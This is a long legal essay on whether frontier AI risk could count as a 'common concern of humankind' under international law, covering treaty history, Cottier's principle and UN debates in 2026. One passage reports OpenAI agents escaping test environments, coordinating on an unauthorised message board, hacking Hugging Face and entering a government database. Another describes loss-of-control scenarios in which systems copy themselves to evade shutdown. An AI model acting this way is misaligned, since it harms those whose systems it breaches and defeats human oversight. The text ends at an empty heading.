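# Frontier AI risk as a common concern of humankind: what the legal framing would require and permit

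## The idea of a common concern of humankind

In international law, a common concern of humankind is a problem that every state has a legitimate interest in solving, wherever it arises. States have applied the label to climate change and the loss of biodiversity. It allows more states to speak about a problem, but it creates no world authority and takes no land, resource or company away from anyone. Lawyers still disagree about whether it also obliges states to act.

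Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies build. Discussion of catastrophe centres on three dangers. People could use a model's expertise to make biological, chemical or other weapons. AI agents can break into and disrupt computer systems with little human direction. Developers could also lose control of a system, leaving it to pursue goals nobody chose, with people unable to correct it or shut it down. Experts disagree about how likely each danger is, but any of them could cause harm beyond the host state, meaning the state with jurisdiction over the developer or the computers it uses.

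Climate change resembles frontier AI risk in that some states contribute far more than others to a danger that reaches all of them. The similarity raises the question whether frontier AI risk could also count as a common concern, and what the law would then require of states and permit them to do. The answer depends on how states make law.

### Where international law comes from

States make international law through their agreements and conduct, since there is no world legislature. According to the jurist James Crawford in *Sources of International Law*, a proposed rule may count as law if at least one recognised source supports it. The usual list of these sources is in Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, which must apply them when it decides disputes.

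The list begins with treaties, written agreements that bind only the states that have joined them. Next is custom, which the Statute describes as "a general practice accepted as law". A customary rule exists when states generally behave in a certain way and do so because they think the law requires it. Custom binds states that have signed nothing, which is why it matters so much for a technology that has few treaties of its own. One customary rule is the duty of prevention, which requires a state to use due diligence, meaning appropriate efforts, to stop activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant harm beyond its borders. The Statute then lists general principles of law, such as good faith, which national legal systems have in common.

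The list also includes judicial decisions and the writings of leading scholars, but only as "subsidiary means" for determining what the rules are. They can be excellent evidence of a rule, but they do not create one. Formally, this is also true of the court's advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on states' climate obligations, however much weight governments give it.

Article 38 does not list resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. On matters such as climate, these resolutions are recommendations, which a government can ignore without breaking the law. But when governments vote for the same wording year after year and then act on it, they supply evidence that they accept it as law. Negotiators also often copy a resolution's wording into a treaty. Crawford notes more generally that the sources influence one another in practice.

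The legal effect of a statement in a treaty depends a good deal on where it appears. The 1992 *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC) opens with the words "The Parties to this Convention", followed by a long series of clauses, called recitals, that begin with "Acknowledging", "Concerned", "Noting" or "Recalling". The recitals form the preamble, which ends with "Have agreed as follows". The parties' undertakings come only after those words. Article 2 sets the objective of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent dangerous human interference with the climate.

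The Convention on Biological Diversity, also of 1992, has the same structure, and its Article 14 shows the difference in legal effect. A party that learns of an imminent or grave danger to biodiversity abroad, originating under its own jurisdiction, must immediately notify the states at risk (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2011). The duty applies only "as far as possible and as appropriate", but a government that withheld such news could still be in breach of the article, whereas it could not breach a recital in that way.

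A preamble still has legal uses. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters read each article in its context, which includes the preamble. A court choosing between a narrow and a generous reading of a duty to cooperate may therefore draw on how the parties described the problem in the preamble. A preamble can also restate a rule that binds states independently of the treaty, as the UNFCCC's does when it recalls states' responsibility not to damage the environment of other states.

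### From Malta's proposal to the Paris Agreement

Cottier, Aerni and colleagues (2014), in *The Principle of Common Concern and Climate Change*, trace the idea back to the dispute over fur seals in the Bering Sea, in which one side argued that a common interest justified protective measures on the high seas. In a 1949 treaty on tuna, the parties called the fish "of common concern" to themselves because they all continued to catch them. In both cases, the interest was shared by a handful of states that exploited the same stock, rather than by humankind.

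In 1988 Malta asked the UN General Assembly to take up an item titled "Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind". The Assembly welcomed the initiative but replaced "heritage" with "concern". Resolution 43/53, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind*, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 6 December 1988, begins its operative part by recognizing that "climate change is a common concern of mankind", on the ground that climate is an essential condition of life on earth. The resolution gives no reason for the change, but the new term clearly describes a problem that people face together rather than a thing they hold together.

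In the rest of the resolution, the Assembly endorsed the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, determined that states should deal with the problem "within a global framework", and asked the heads of the UN's environmental and meteorological bodies to recommend, among other things, elements for a possible convention. In addressing governments, it used the verbs "urges", "calls upon" and "encourages". States adopted the convention less than four years later.

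In the first recital of the UNFCCC, the parties acknowledge that the changing climate and its harmful effects are "a common concern of humankind". In the third recital of the biodiversity convention, the parties affirm that "the conservation of biological diversity is a common concern of humankind". The climate negotiators applied the label to the change and its effects rather than to the atmosphere, and the biodiversity negotiators applied it to conservation rather than to plants and animals. In the next two recitals of the biodiversity convention, the parties reaffirm that states have sovereign rights over their own biological resources and are responsible for conserving them.

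The 2001 International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture uses the phrase more loosely. It calls the crop resources themselves "a common concern of all countries", because every country's farming depends on plants that originated elsewhere. As in Malta's case, the wording began as heritage: in a non-binding undertaking of 1983, governments had called the same resources "a heritage of mankind" that should be available without restriction. By 2001 they had retreated to concern, and they opened only 64 crops and forages to the treaty's system of exchange, leaving the rest under national control. A 2003 convention on intangible cultural heritage, such as crafts and oral traditions, also mentions a common concern, but Cottier and colleagues find no normative use of the phrase in it.

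In 2015 the parties to the Paris Agreement repeated the statement that climate change is a common concern of humankind, again in the preamble. In a later book chapter, *The Principle of Common Concern of Humankind*, Thomas Cottier notes that the original 1992 statement is "not further qualified" and could be read as stating the obvious, since a changing climate affects everyone. He also reads it as an admission that if people cause part of the change, they have a responsibility to deal with it.

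The phrase appeared in the operative part of a non-binding resolution in 1988, but the binding treaties that use it do so only in their preambles. This makes it a little awkward to base duties on the phrase.

### A nodule and a rainforest

Before the idea of common concern, a government could answer most foreign criticism of how it managed its own land by saying that this was a domestic affair. A neighbouring state did have a legal complaint if smoke from a smelter crossed the border and killed its crops. But if a government let a species die out that lived only within its territory, nobody outside the country had suffered damage in the ordinary sense, and other states had little standing to object. Once states agreed that conserving biodiversity was a common concern, such an extinction became their legitimate business as well. *The Convention on Biological Diversity*, an overview by the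 International Environmental Law Research Centre (IELRC), describes this as a new qualification of the principle of sovereignty, under which states have a duty to cooperate in managing resources within their own jurisdiction.

People often confuse a common concern with the common heritage of mankind, a rival label that goes much further. The easiest way to tell them apart is to compare how each regime treats the same object.

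Manganese nodules, lumps of metal ore about the size of a potato, lie on the floor of the Pacific beyond the continental shelf of any state. Lawyers call this zone the Area. Under the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, a section of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, the Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and no state, company or person may appropriate the nodules. All rights in them belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. A mining company may obtain and sell nodules only under the Authority's rules. A state whose ship is directly above a nodule has no better claim to it than a landlocked state on another continent. But Cottier (2012), in *The Emerging Principle of Common Concern*, judged that the scheme for shared exploitation had "remained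 without practical effect".

A rainforest that lies wholly inside one country still belongs to that country, even though the loss of its species is a common concern. The government may grant logging licences, keep the revenue and turn away foreign rangers. As a party to the biodiversity convention, it must also, as far as possible and as appropriate, set up protected areas, regulate activities that do serious damage, and require an assessment of projects likely to cause such damage. Other parties may ask how it is carrying out these duties, press it to do better and negotiate with it, but they cannot fell, guard or sell the trees, or run the forest. The convention also commits the parties to cooperate in paying for conservation, particularly in developing countries. Cottier and colleagues report the view of the lawyer Harald Hohmann that notions like common concern make the territorial state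 a kind of trustee for the world community and oblige other states to support it.

The regimes overlap somewhat. One objective of the biodiversity convention is the fair sharing of benefits from genetic resources, and Cottier's 2012 outline counts this as perhaps the most important field in which common heritage has had real influence. Even there, a company that develops a drug from a rainforest plant shares its gains with the country that supplied the plant, not with mankind as a whole.

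The rainforest is the closer analogy for AI. A frontier model belongs to a company, and the computers that run it are in a state that can regulate them. Treating the model as a common concern would leave ownership unchanged. Treating it as common heritage would mean asking the company and the host state to give up ownership, which states have accepted mainly for places that none of them controlled.

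### Cottier's proposed principle

Cottier and colleagues read "common concern" as agreement that a shared problem exists, which does not by itself create an obligation to act. Cottier, a professor of European and international economic law at the University of Bern, proposes a legal principle that would create one. He capitalizes "Common Concern of Humankind" when he means this principle and uses lower case for the phrase that treaties already contain.

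Cottier starts from a problem of incentives. States keep their trade promises fairly well because each gains directly from the others' compliance. With climate change, a state pays for its own efforts while everyone benefits, including those who do nothing, so it is cheaper to wait for others. He thinks a duty to cooperate cannot overcome this problem on its own, and cites the disappointing results of the climate treaties as evidence. His principle therefore has three parts.

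**A duty to cooperate.** States must work together on a common concern even where no treaty has yet assigned their responsibilities. Cottier and colleagues justify this duty on the grounds that when many states' actions cause damage, no single state can answer for it, and the burden calls for joint action and a fair division.

Each state would have a duty to address the common concern within its own territory, even without a treaty. Cottier contrasts this duty with the established principle of permanent sovereignty over natural resources, which authorises a government to manage its resources as it sees fit. On his view, a state that had ratified no climate agreement would still have an international duty to cut emissions.

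The boldest part of Cottier's proposal would let states respond to others' inaction on a common concern. Under traditional law, which he traces to the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, a state that wants to regulate conduct abroad needs a sufficient link to its own territory. Competition authorities can pursue a foreign cartel, for example, because it raises prices in their own market. Cottier would drop this requirement where the foreign conduct harms a common concern. A government could then act against goods whose makers flagrantly ignore global warming, wherever they are made. The same reasoning might let a state restrict market access for an AI model from a country that refuses to regulate its developers.

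Cottier limits this power to measures that comply with existing treaties, above all the law of the World Trade Organization, with its rules against discrimination between trading partners and between foreign and domestic goods. He also distinguishes a right to act abroad from a duty to do so. He sees a duty emerging in one field, the protection of civilians from mass killing, and says that extending it elsewhere "requires a full debate and discussion". He is not entirely consistent on this point, since in the pages on trade he writes that states would be obliged, not merely allowed, to use the trade measures open to them.

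Cottier's favourite example is the European Union's extension of its emissions trading scheme to all civil flights to and from its territory. The Union withdrew the measure after other governments objected strongly, but Cottier considers it a success because it brought governments to negotiate at the International Civil Aviation Organization. He therefore sees unilateral action as a way to prompt cooperation. The example supports this political claim better than it supports the legal side of his theory, because the EU's Court of Justice had already upheld the scheme in 2011 under existing law, without any principle of Common Concern.

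One objection is that powerful states would use the principle to protect their own industries and call it solidarity. Cottier concedes that this will happen, but replies that trade tribunals regularly separate honest measures from disguised protectionism and could do so here. That answer is fair where a tribunal has jurisdiction and governments respect its rulings, but weaker otherwise. Cottier also expects "opposition, resistance and perhaps retaliation" when large powers act on the principle.

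None of this is settled law. Cottier introduces the principle with "it is submitted", the phrase lawyers use for their own arguments, and writes that international law "should" recognise it. In 2012 he called the scope of Common Concern "still largely undefined". Under Article 38, a scholar's writings can help a court identify a rule but cannot create one. For the principle to bind, states would have to write it into the articles of a treaty, or practise it and accept it as custom. Cottier describes the second route as a process of claim and response, in which one state claims that a matter is a common concern and others accept or reject the claim through their words and actions.

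The three parts also differ in how much support they have in existing law. Cooperation has the most, since states have already promised it in many treaties. The duty to act at home overlaps with the customary duty of prevention, and Cottier and colleagues say the foremost open question is how far Common Concern goes beyond the existing obligation to avoid harm across borders. The power to act against conduct abroad has the least support, because it requires states to accept foreign regulation on grounds that most of them have never agreed to.

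## Whether frontier AI risk qualifies as a common concern

The case for treating frontier AI risk as a common concern of humankind rests on three premises. The first is that the harm crosses borders and no state can avert it alone. The second is that the harm is serious for humanity as a whole, not only for its immediate victims. The third is that states have recognized the problem as one that belongs to all of them. Facts about the technology can settle the first two, at least in principle. Recognition depends on what governments have said and done, and without it, calling the risk a common concern has no legal effect, even if the first two premises hold.

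### How high the threshold is

In his 2012 outline, Cottier describes common concerns as matters that affect the international system "in terms of stability and viability of the entire globe". They touch everyone, he writes, materially or morally, directly or indirectly, and "sooner or later". States today mainly recognise environmental examples, namely climate change, the loss of biodiversity and the depletion of fish on the high seas, but he argues that they should also recognise the stability of the financial, monetary and trading systems and the protection of basic human rights. He declines to draw up a closed list because globalisation and "technological advance" may produce new problems, so a danger from a new technology can qualify.

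Whether a problem affects everyone is a loose test if indirect and moral effects count, because almost any serious injustice would pass it. Calling all such problems common concerns would give no reason to treat any of them specially. The General Assembly's 1988 resolution implies a stricter standard of gravity, since governments called climate change a common concern because climate is an essential condition of life on earth.

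Existing practice does not require a common concern to involve cross-border harm. A beetle that lives in a single valley can die out without physically harming anyone abroad, yet states made the conservation of biodiversity a common concern. Requiring cross-border harm for AI would set a higher bar than governments set for biodiversity. The stricter test is still worth applying, because the states that host AI developers will resist the label, and they will find it harder to call a danger a domestic matter if it plainly spreads across borders.

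### Hard examples

An AI-assisted pathogen is the easiest case for treating frontier AI risk as a common concern. If someone used a model running in another country to design a virus that spreads from person to person, and then released it, no government could keep the virus out for long. Even a state with perfect laws for its own developers would depend on the laws of every other state with a capable model. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, includes biological and chemical weapons among the dangers that recur in national policies. In its view, almost no government disagrees.

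States could call pandemics that AI makes easier to start a common concern, even though AI is only one possible cause of pandemics. The climate negotiators also named a harm and left its causes, such as coal, out of the label. The argument does not extend to every weapon. A chemical attack on one city, planned with a model's help, would be an atrocity, but its physical effects would be local, and ordinary criminal law and police cooperation would be the natural response.

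An AI agent that breaks into foreign computer systems clearly has reach across borders. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a swarm of agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Australia's prime minister later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also entered a government health database. But a single intrusion lacks gravity, and Australia can take up its complaint with the United States, as states have long done over smoke that drifts across a border.

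The assessment changes if agents could disable hospitals, power grids or payment systems in many countries at once. By Cottier's standard, a danger to the world's financial system would be enough by itself to qualify as a common concern. No one can say exactly when a series of break-ins becomes a common concern, and opponents of the label could exploit that vagueness. The practical solution is for states to write a minimum scale into whatever text they adopt.

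Loss of control is potentially the gravest example and the hardest to establish. A system pursuing goals nobody chose might copy itself onto computers in several countries, and a shutdown order from the host state would then reach only some of the copies. The UN's scientific panel on AI concluded that the Hugging Face incident offers no assurance that people can reliably control such systems, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. That finding is weaker than a prediction that people will lose control. GCSP's commentary calls this danger the most debated on its list, though it also appears in national threat assessments.

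Experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe matter more for deciding how much states must do about frontier AI risk than for deciding whether it is a common concern. Governments called climate change a common concern before they were certain about it, in the same resolution in which they endorsed the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had not yet assessed anything. A sceptic could argue that frontier AI risk is too improbable to qualify by quoting Cottier, who writes that common concerns are not "isolated and remote". In context, he seems to mean remote from the rest of the world, not improbable.

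A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to users in one country does not qualify as a common concern. The harm may be terrible, but the users' government can fine the provider, order changes or block the service. If the same chatbot hurts people in fifty countries, the problem is widespread, as road accidents are, but each government can still protect its own public without waiting for the others. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that Americans' representatives would regulate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. His advice suits the chatbot but does not help much against a virus, which can spread across borders.

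Job losses from AI are a less clear case. A company in one country can replace workers in another with software, so the effect crosses borders. A sudden worldwide collapse of employment could also threaten the economic stability that Cottier counts as a common concern. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, named "deepening inequalities" beside runaway AI and the climate crisis as existential threats. But governments keep most of the tools for handling ordinary displacement, such as taxes, retraining and unemployment benefits, and guard them closely. If the label covered AI's effect on wages, it would be hard to explain why it did not cover trade or automation in general.

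A related worry is that a few people or states could use frontier models to dominate everyone else. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Security Council that concentration of power was one of three major threats, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. This threat has reach and gravity, but it is also the one states are least likely to recognize as a common concern, because those most able to concentrate power would have to acknowledge that they pose it.

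Military AI raises the same difficulty more sharply. Before the Council's meeting, a European diplomat wondered whether algorithms reacting to each other might one day trigger a war, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. Few harms would be more serious or widespread, yet recognition of the problem as a shared one has been receding. In 2024 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a draft on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with only North Korea and Russia against, according to UN Press' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States switched to voting against a similar text, arguing that it might lead to a global regime of centralised control, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports.

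In 2025 the committee also voted 118 to 9 for a draft resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The opponents included North Korea, France, Israel and Russia, according to UN Press, and the United States, according to the Arms Control Association. All five have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed it. A declaration on AI that included weapons would probably lose the support of the governments whose agreement mattered most.

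There is also a principled reason to treat weapons separately. Climate change and species extinction are side effects that no government wants, whereas governments buy weapons because of the harm they can do. An accidental nuclear war is closer to an unwanted side effect, and a future text might reasonably include it. For now, the strongest candidates are engineered pandemics, disruption by AI agents that affects many countries at once, and loss of control. GCSP's commentary adds mass persuasion to a similar list, but that is a doubtful candidate because governments would struggle to agree on where persuasion becomes manipulation.

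### Two host states, useful models and private owners

According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, the United States and China dominate AI development. If an agreement between them could remove most of the danger, it is not obvious why the other 191 UN members should be involved. The two have already begun to reach agreements. The Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents among the developments of September 2026.

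This objection confuses the states that can reduce a danger with the states that are exposed to it. A small island state emits almost no greenhouse gas but still has a legitimate interest in the climate. Under the 1949 tuna treaty, by contrast, the states that threatened the stock were more or less the same states that stood to lose it. AI risk is closer to the climate case. If the United States and China agreed to warn each other of incidents, that agreement alone would not oblige either to warn Australia, which is also exposed. The group of states that host frontier developers may also grow. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, already has its own framework for frontier risks.

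The objection has force as a point about remedies. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could plausibly reduce the danger faster than a treaty among all states. Treating AI risk as a common concern does not rule out such an agreement, because every state can have an interest in the result even if those two negotiate first.

A harder objection to answer is that AI is a general-purpose technology with large benefits, while carbon dioxide is a pollutant. Part of the reply is that fossil fuels also brought great benefits, and governments applied the "common concern" label to the changing climate rather than to energy. They can likewise apply it to particular dangers of AI rather than to the technology itself. The remaining difference is that AI has no unit equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne adds about the same warming wherever it is emitted, so negotiators can count tonnes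 and divide them up. For AI, regulators often use the amount of computation used to train a model, with about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as a reference point in both South Korea and China, but this is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

The AI capability that causes harm can also be the one that prevents it, whereas nobody needs carbon dioxide to protect themselves from climate change. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had defended itself against OpenAI's agents with a Chinese model because it faced fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He argued that the greater danger was the unequal distribution of AI between attackers and defenders, and between powerful states and the rest. On this view, a rule that only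 held capabilities back could leave defenders worse off.

The objection limits what states can sensibly include in the category, but it does not show that AI risk falls outside it. A declaration that "AI" is a common concern would cover medical research and school tutoring as well as pandemics, and would invite disputes about access to technology. States could avoid most of these problems by limiting the declaration to specified catastrophic risks.

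The last objection is that the risk arises within private companies on the territory of sovereign states. Most of this objection would also apply to the biodiversity convention, which treats conservation as a common concern even though species live within states, often on private land, and private companies cut down forests. In Cottier's account, the principle adds a layer of responsibility to sovereignty without displacing it.

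To reach agreement, however, the biodiversity negotiators had to reaffirm states' sovereign rights in the same preamble that called conservation a common concern, and host states would very likely demand a similar passage on AI. Other states' interest in AI risk is hardly less legitimate than their interest in forests, but it is harder to act on. Foreign governments can watch a forest shrink in satellite images, whereas a dangerous capability may be known only to the company that tested for it.

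### What governments have said

Cottier's process of claim and response depends on words as well as conduct, and governments have said a great deal about AI since 2023.

The Bletchley Declaration is the closest states have come to accepting that frontier AI risk is both international and grave. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union adopted it at a summit in Britain in November 2023. They wrote that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or not. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned unintended problems of control. The declaration is not binding, only a small share of UN members signed it, and it does not use the phrase "common concern of humankind".

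In the General Assembly, governments found it easiest to agree about the benefits of AI. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, drafted by the United States, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, without a vote (Mishra 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). Resolution 78/311 followed in July, on China's initiative. In it governments called for help in widening developing countries' access to AI. It had the backing of 140 countries (Vedomosti 2026, *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией*), including the United States (Oneindia, *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*). Both resolutions concern civilian AI. They are good evidence that states see AI as a proper subject for the Assembly, but rather weak evidence about catastrophic risk, which was not what governments were deciding.

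The Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, has the same emphasis. In it, they undertook to improve the international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity". The compact led to UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. Governments adopted the resolution by consensus, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), published by Spain's Foreign Ministry.

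The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members with 117 states in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* quotes an American diplomat who called the panel a serious overreach and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour. The United States was almost alone in its opposition, but the vote was about an institution, not the danger from frontier AI.

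### The Security Council, 23 September 2026

France, as president of the Security Council, convened a meeting on frontier AI during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but the Center on International Cooperation describes this meeting as the Council's first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for international peace and security because it makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

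If the Security Council accepted France's argument, AI risk would be a shared matter on a different legal basis from common concern. The UN Charter lets the Council bind all member states when it finds a threat to peace, which goes much further than a treaty recital can. But only the Council's fifteen members hold this power, and five of them can veto a decision, including the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. A common concern gives every state a legitimate interest in the matter, including states that never sit on the Council.

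The invited speakers argued that the risk was both global in reach and grave. Bengio told the Council that it faced a threat that does not respect borders and "that none can contain alone". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" and that no leader, company or nation could manage it alone. He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. These statements are useful evidence about the danger, and one notably came from a developer. They do not show that states recognize a common concern, because neither a scientist nor a company can accept one on a state's behalf.

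The governments were more divided. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and urged states to write common rules within the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that preventing disasters could not be left to technology companies. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reported that Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI, but wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any dialogue to be between governments and by consensus.

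Kratsios said that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a global scheme to control what the administration now calls superintelligence. He added that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In his speech to the Assembly the day before, President Trump had mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all". Kratsios did, however, support sharing best practices, and he described the government's work with frontier developers on testing new models. The American position therefore combines scepticism about the worst dangers with a firm and much clearer objection to international institutions.

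China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer international cooperation and equal attention to development and security. He directed most of his criticism at "certain major Powers", which he accused of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and said it should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

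### The Second Committee vote

Two months later, a committee vote showed how easily disputes about access and procedure arise around the subject. On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. According to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), 79 states voted in favour, including Brazil, India and China, and 57 voted against.

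Reports differ on the number of abstentions. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), like reports from other Russian outlets, gives 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 and attributes the result to a UN press release. After the committee's approval, the full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

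Russia and its co-sponsors wanted to oppose the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, widen developing countries' access to it and affirm the UN's central role in discussing it. Their draft excluded military uses. The opponents' reasons had little to do with danger. The American delegate said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before discussions there had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but insisted on respect for the mandates the Assembly had already set. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue.

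The vote shows that a large group of states, though fewer than half of the UN's members, link the governance of AI to a fairer share of the technology, and that many wealthy states resist that link when Russia makes it. The 79 votes in favour and 57 against are not a count of support for the idea that frontier AI risk concerns everyone. Britain and France had argued for something close to that idea in September, yet Britain and the European Union were among the opponents in November.

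### The missing phrase and its nearest equivalents

No treaty, General Assembly resolution or summit declaration appears to call frontier AI risk a "common concern of humankind". The phrases that come closest mostly refer to something other than frontier AI risk.

Fu's phrase "shared asset for all humanity" refers to the technology itself, and he used it to argue for wider access. In that respect it is closer to common heritage than to common concern. It resembles Malta's 1988 proposal, which governments accepted only after replacing the word "heritage". A Chinese text that calls AI a shared asset might need a similar change before the US government could consider it.

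People also speak of AI as a global public good. Cottier uses "public good" in the economists' sense of something available to all that one person's use does not diminish. A frontier model does not fit this definition, because its owner can refuse customers. Protection from an engineered pandemic does, because nobody can exclude a neighbouring country from the benefit, so each government is tempted to let others pay for it. The phrase therefore fits the safeguards, although people usually apply it to the models.

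Guterres came closest to calling the danger a common concern when he listed runaway AI among "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis, which states have already recognised as one. But a secretary-general cannot recognise a common concern on behalf of states. Governments raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's 2026 general debate, compared with five statements four years earlier, and questions of control, accountability and fair access were prominent. The count is evidence of intense interest, but it does not distinguish speakers who want cheaper access to models from those who fear losing control of them.

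State conduct gives slightly more support for treating frontier AI risk as a common concern. GCSP's commentary lists South Korea's law on high-performance AI systems, Chinese standards for advanced models, the European Union's duties for the most capable models, and a US executive order of June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. In May the US treasury secretary said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Governments with very different politics evidently take some of the same dangers seriously. But most of these measures protect a state's own public. They do not show that the government believes it owes protection to anyone else, a belief needed for the practice to become customary international law.

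The American objection carries particular weight for the same reason. In its 1969 judgment in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, the International Court of Justice looked for a practice that included the states whose interests a new rule specially affected. A rule on frontier AI would probably affect the United States at least as much as any other state. The Assembly can adopt resolutions by vote, so a large majority could still declare a common concern over American opposition, but it would be difficult to rely on that declaration as evidence of custom.

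Recognition is still possible, and climate change was recognized quickly once a single state had put it on the agenda. A useful test would be a short resolution on engineered pandemics, mass disruption by AI agents and loss of control, with no passage on access to technology or new institutions. The votes would show whether governments reject the concern itself or only the politics around it.

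## What the label adds to existing law

Calling frontier AI risk a common concern of humankind could have three different legal effects. Suppose a company is about to release a model that might help someone design a pandemic virus. The label might place a duty on the host state, such as making the company test the model first. It might permit other states to raise the matter, by asking for the test results or putting the release on a UN agenda. Or it might give them standing, the legal capacity to complain that the host state has breached a duty, even though the model has not harmed them.

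A government is permitted to ask about a release even if the host state was free to allow it. It has standing to bring a claim only if the host state had a duty, because otherwise there is no breach to complain of. A duty does not automatically give every state standing, however. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, had sent into the United States, but a state the fumes had not reached, such as Peru, could not have brought that claim.

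### Three readings of the label

On the minimal reading, "common concern" is preamble language that records why the parties negotiated and has no legal effect of its own. The phrase's place in the treaties gives this reading some initial support. A lawyer who takes this view can still accept that the phrase makes diplomatic complaints more respectable.

On the interpretive reading, the phrase "common concern" widens or strengthens duties that come from other sources. For example, a treaty article might require the parties to exchange "relevant" information about dangerous models, and one party might withhold a test result because the model has never left its territory. If the preamble called the danger a common concern, a court could cite that as a reason to treat the result as relevant. If the treaty had no article on information, the phrase alone would not oblige the party to share the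 result.

On the maximal reading, the label itself creates duties. Cottier takes this position, and two of his former doctoral students, Ahmad and Bogdanova (2025), defend it in *Sovereignty Strikes Back*. They adopt all three parts of his principle but acknowledge that, under present law, duties to cooperate exist only in particular fields, where states have consented to them or custom has established them. No state can therefore claim cooperation as a right on every shared problem. They also concede that no international legal instrument has yet formally endorsed a duty to cooperate arising from common concern, although they say scholars broadly agree that common concern should give rise to one.

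Ahmad and Bogdanova suggest how the label might help turn voluntary practice into customary law. States often send aid after natural disasters without thinking that the law requires it. If they recognised the underlying problem as a common concern, they could come to send aid out of the sense of legal obligation that customary law requires. The argument could apply to AI, where governments already share some testing methods voluntarily. But it fails if governments adopt the label on the understanding that it creates no obligations, because their practice would then remain voluntary.

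They also argue that once a problem is a common concern, its sub-issues are common concerns too, to the extent that they are connected to it. For example, they treat the transfer of low-carbon technology to poorer countries as a common concern because it affects the response to climate change. This argument would worry host states, because by the same reasoning a resolution limited to engineered pandemics and loss of control could extend to exports of the advanced chips that developers use, or to poorer countries' access to defensive models.

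The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies and develops international law, has been cautious about the phrase "common concern of humankind". In 2015 Shinya Murase, its special rapporteur on the atmosphere, proposed applying it to the degradation of the atmosphere, by analogy with climate change. The Commission at first preferred "pressing concern of the international community as a whole", because the legal consequences of the original phrase were unclear. It restored that phrase in its final 2021 text, but only in the preamble.

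### What the Court was asked, and what it answered

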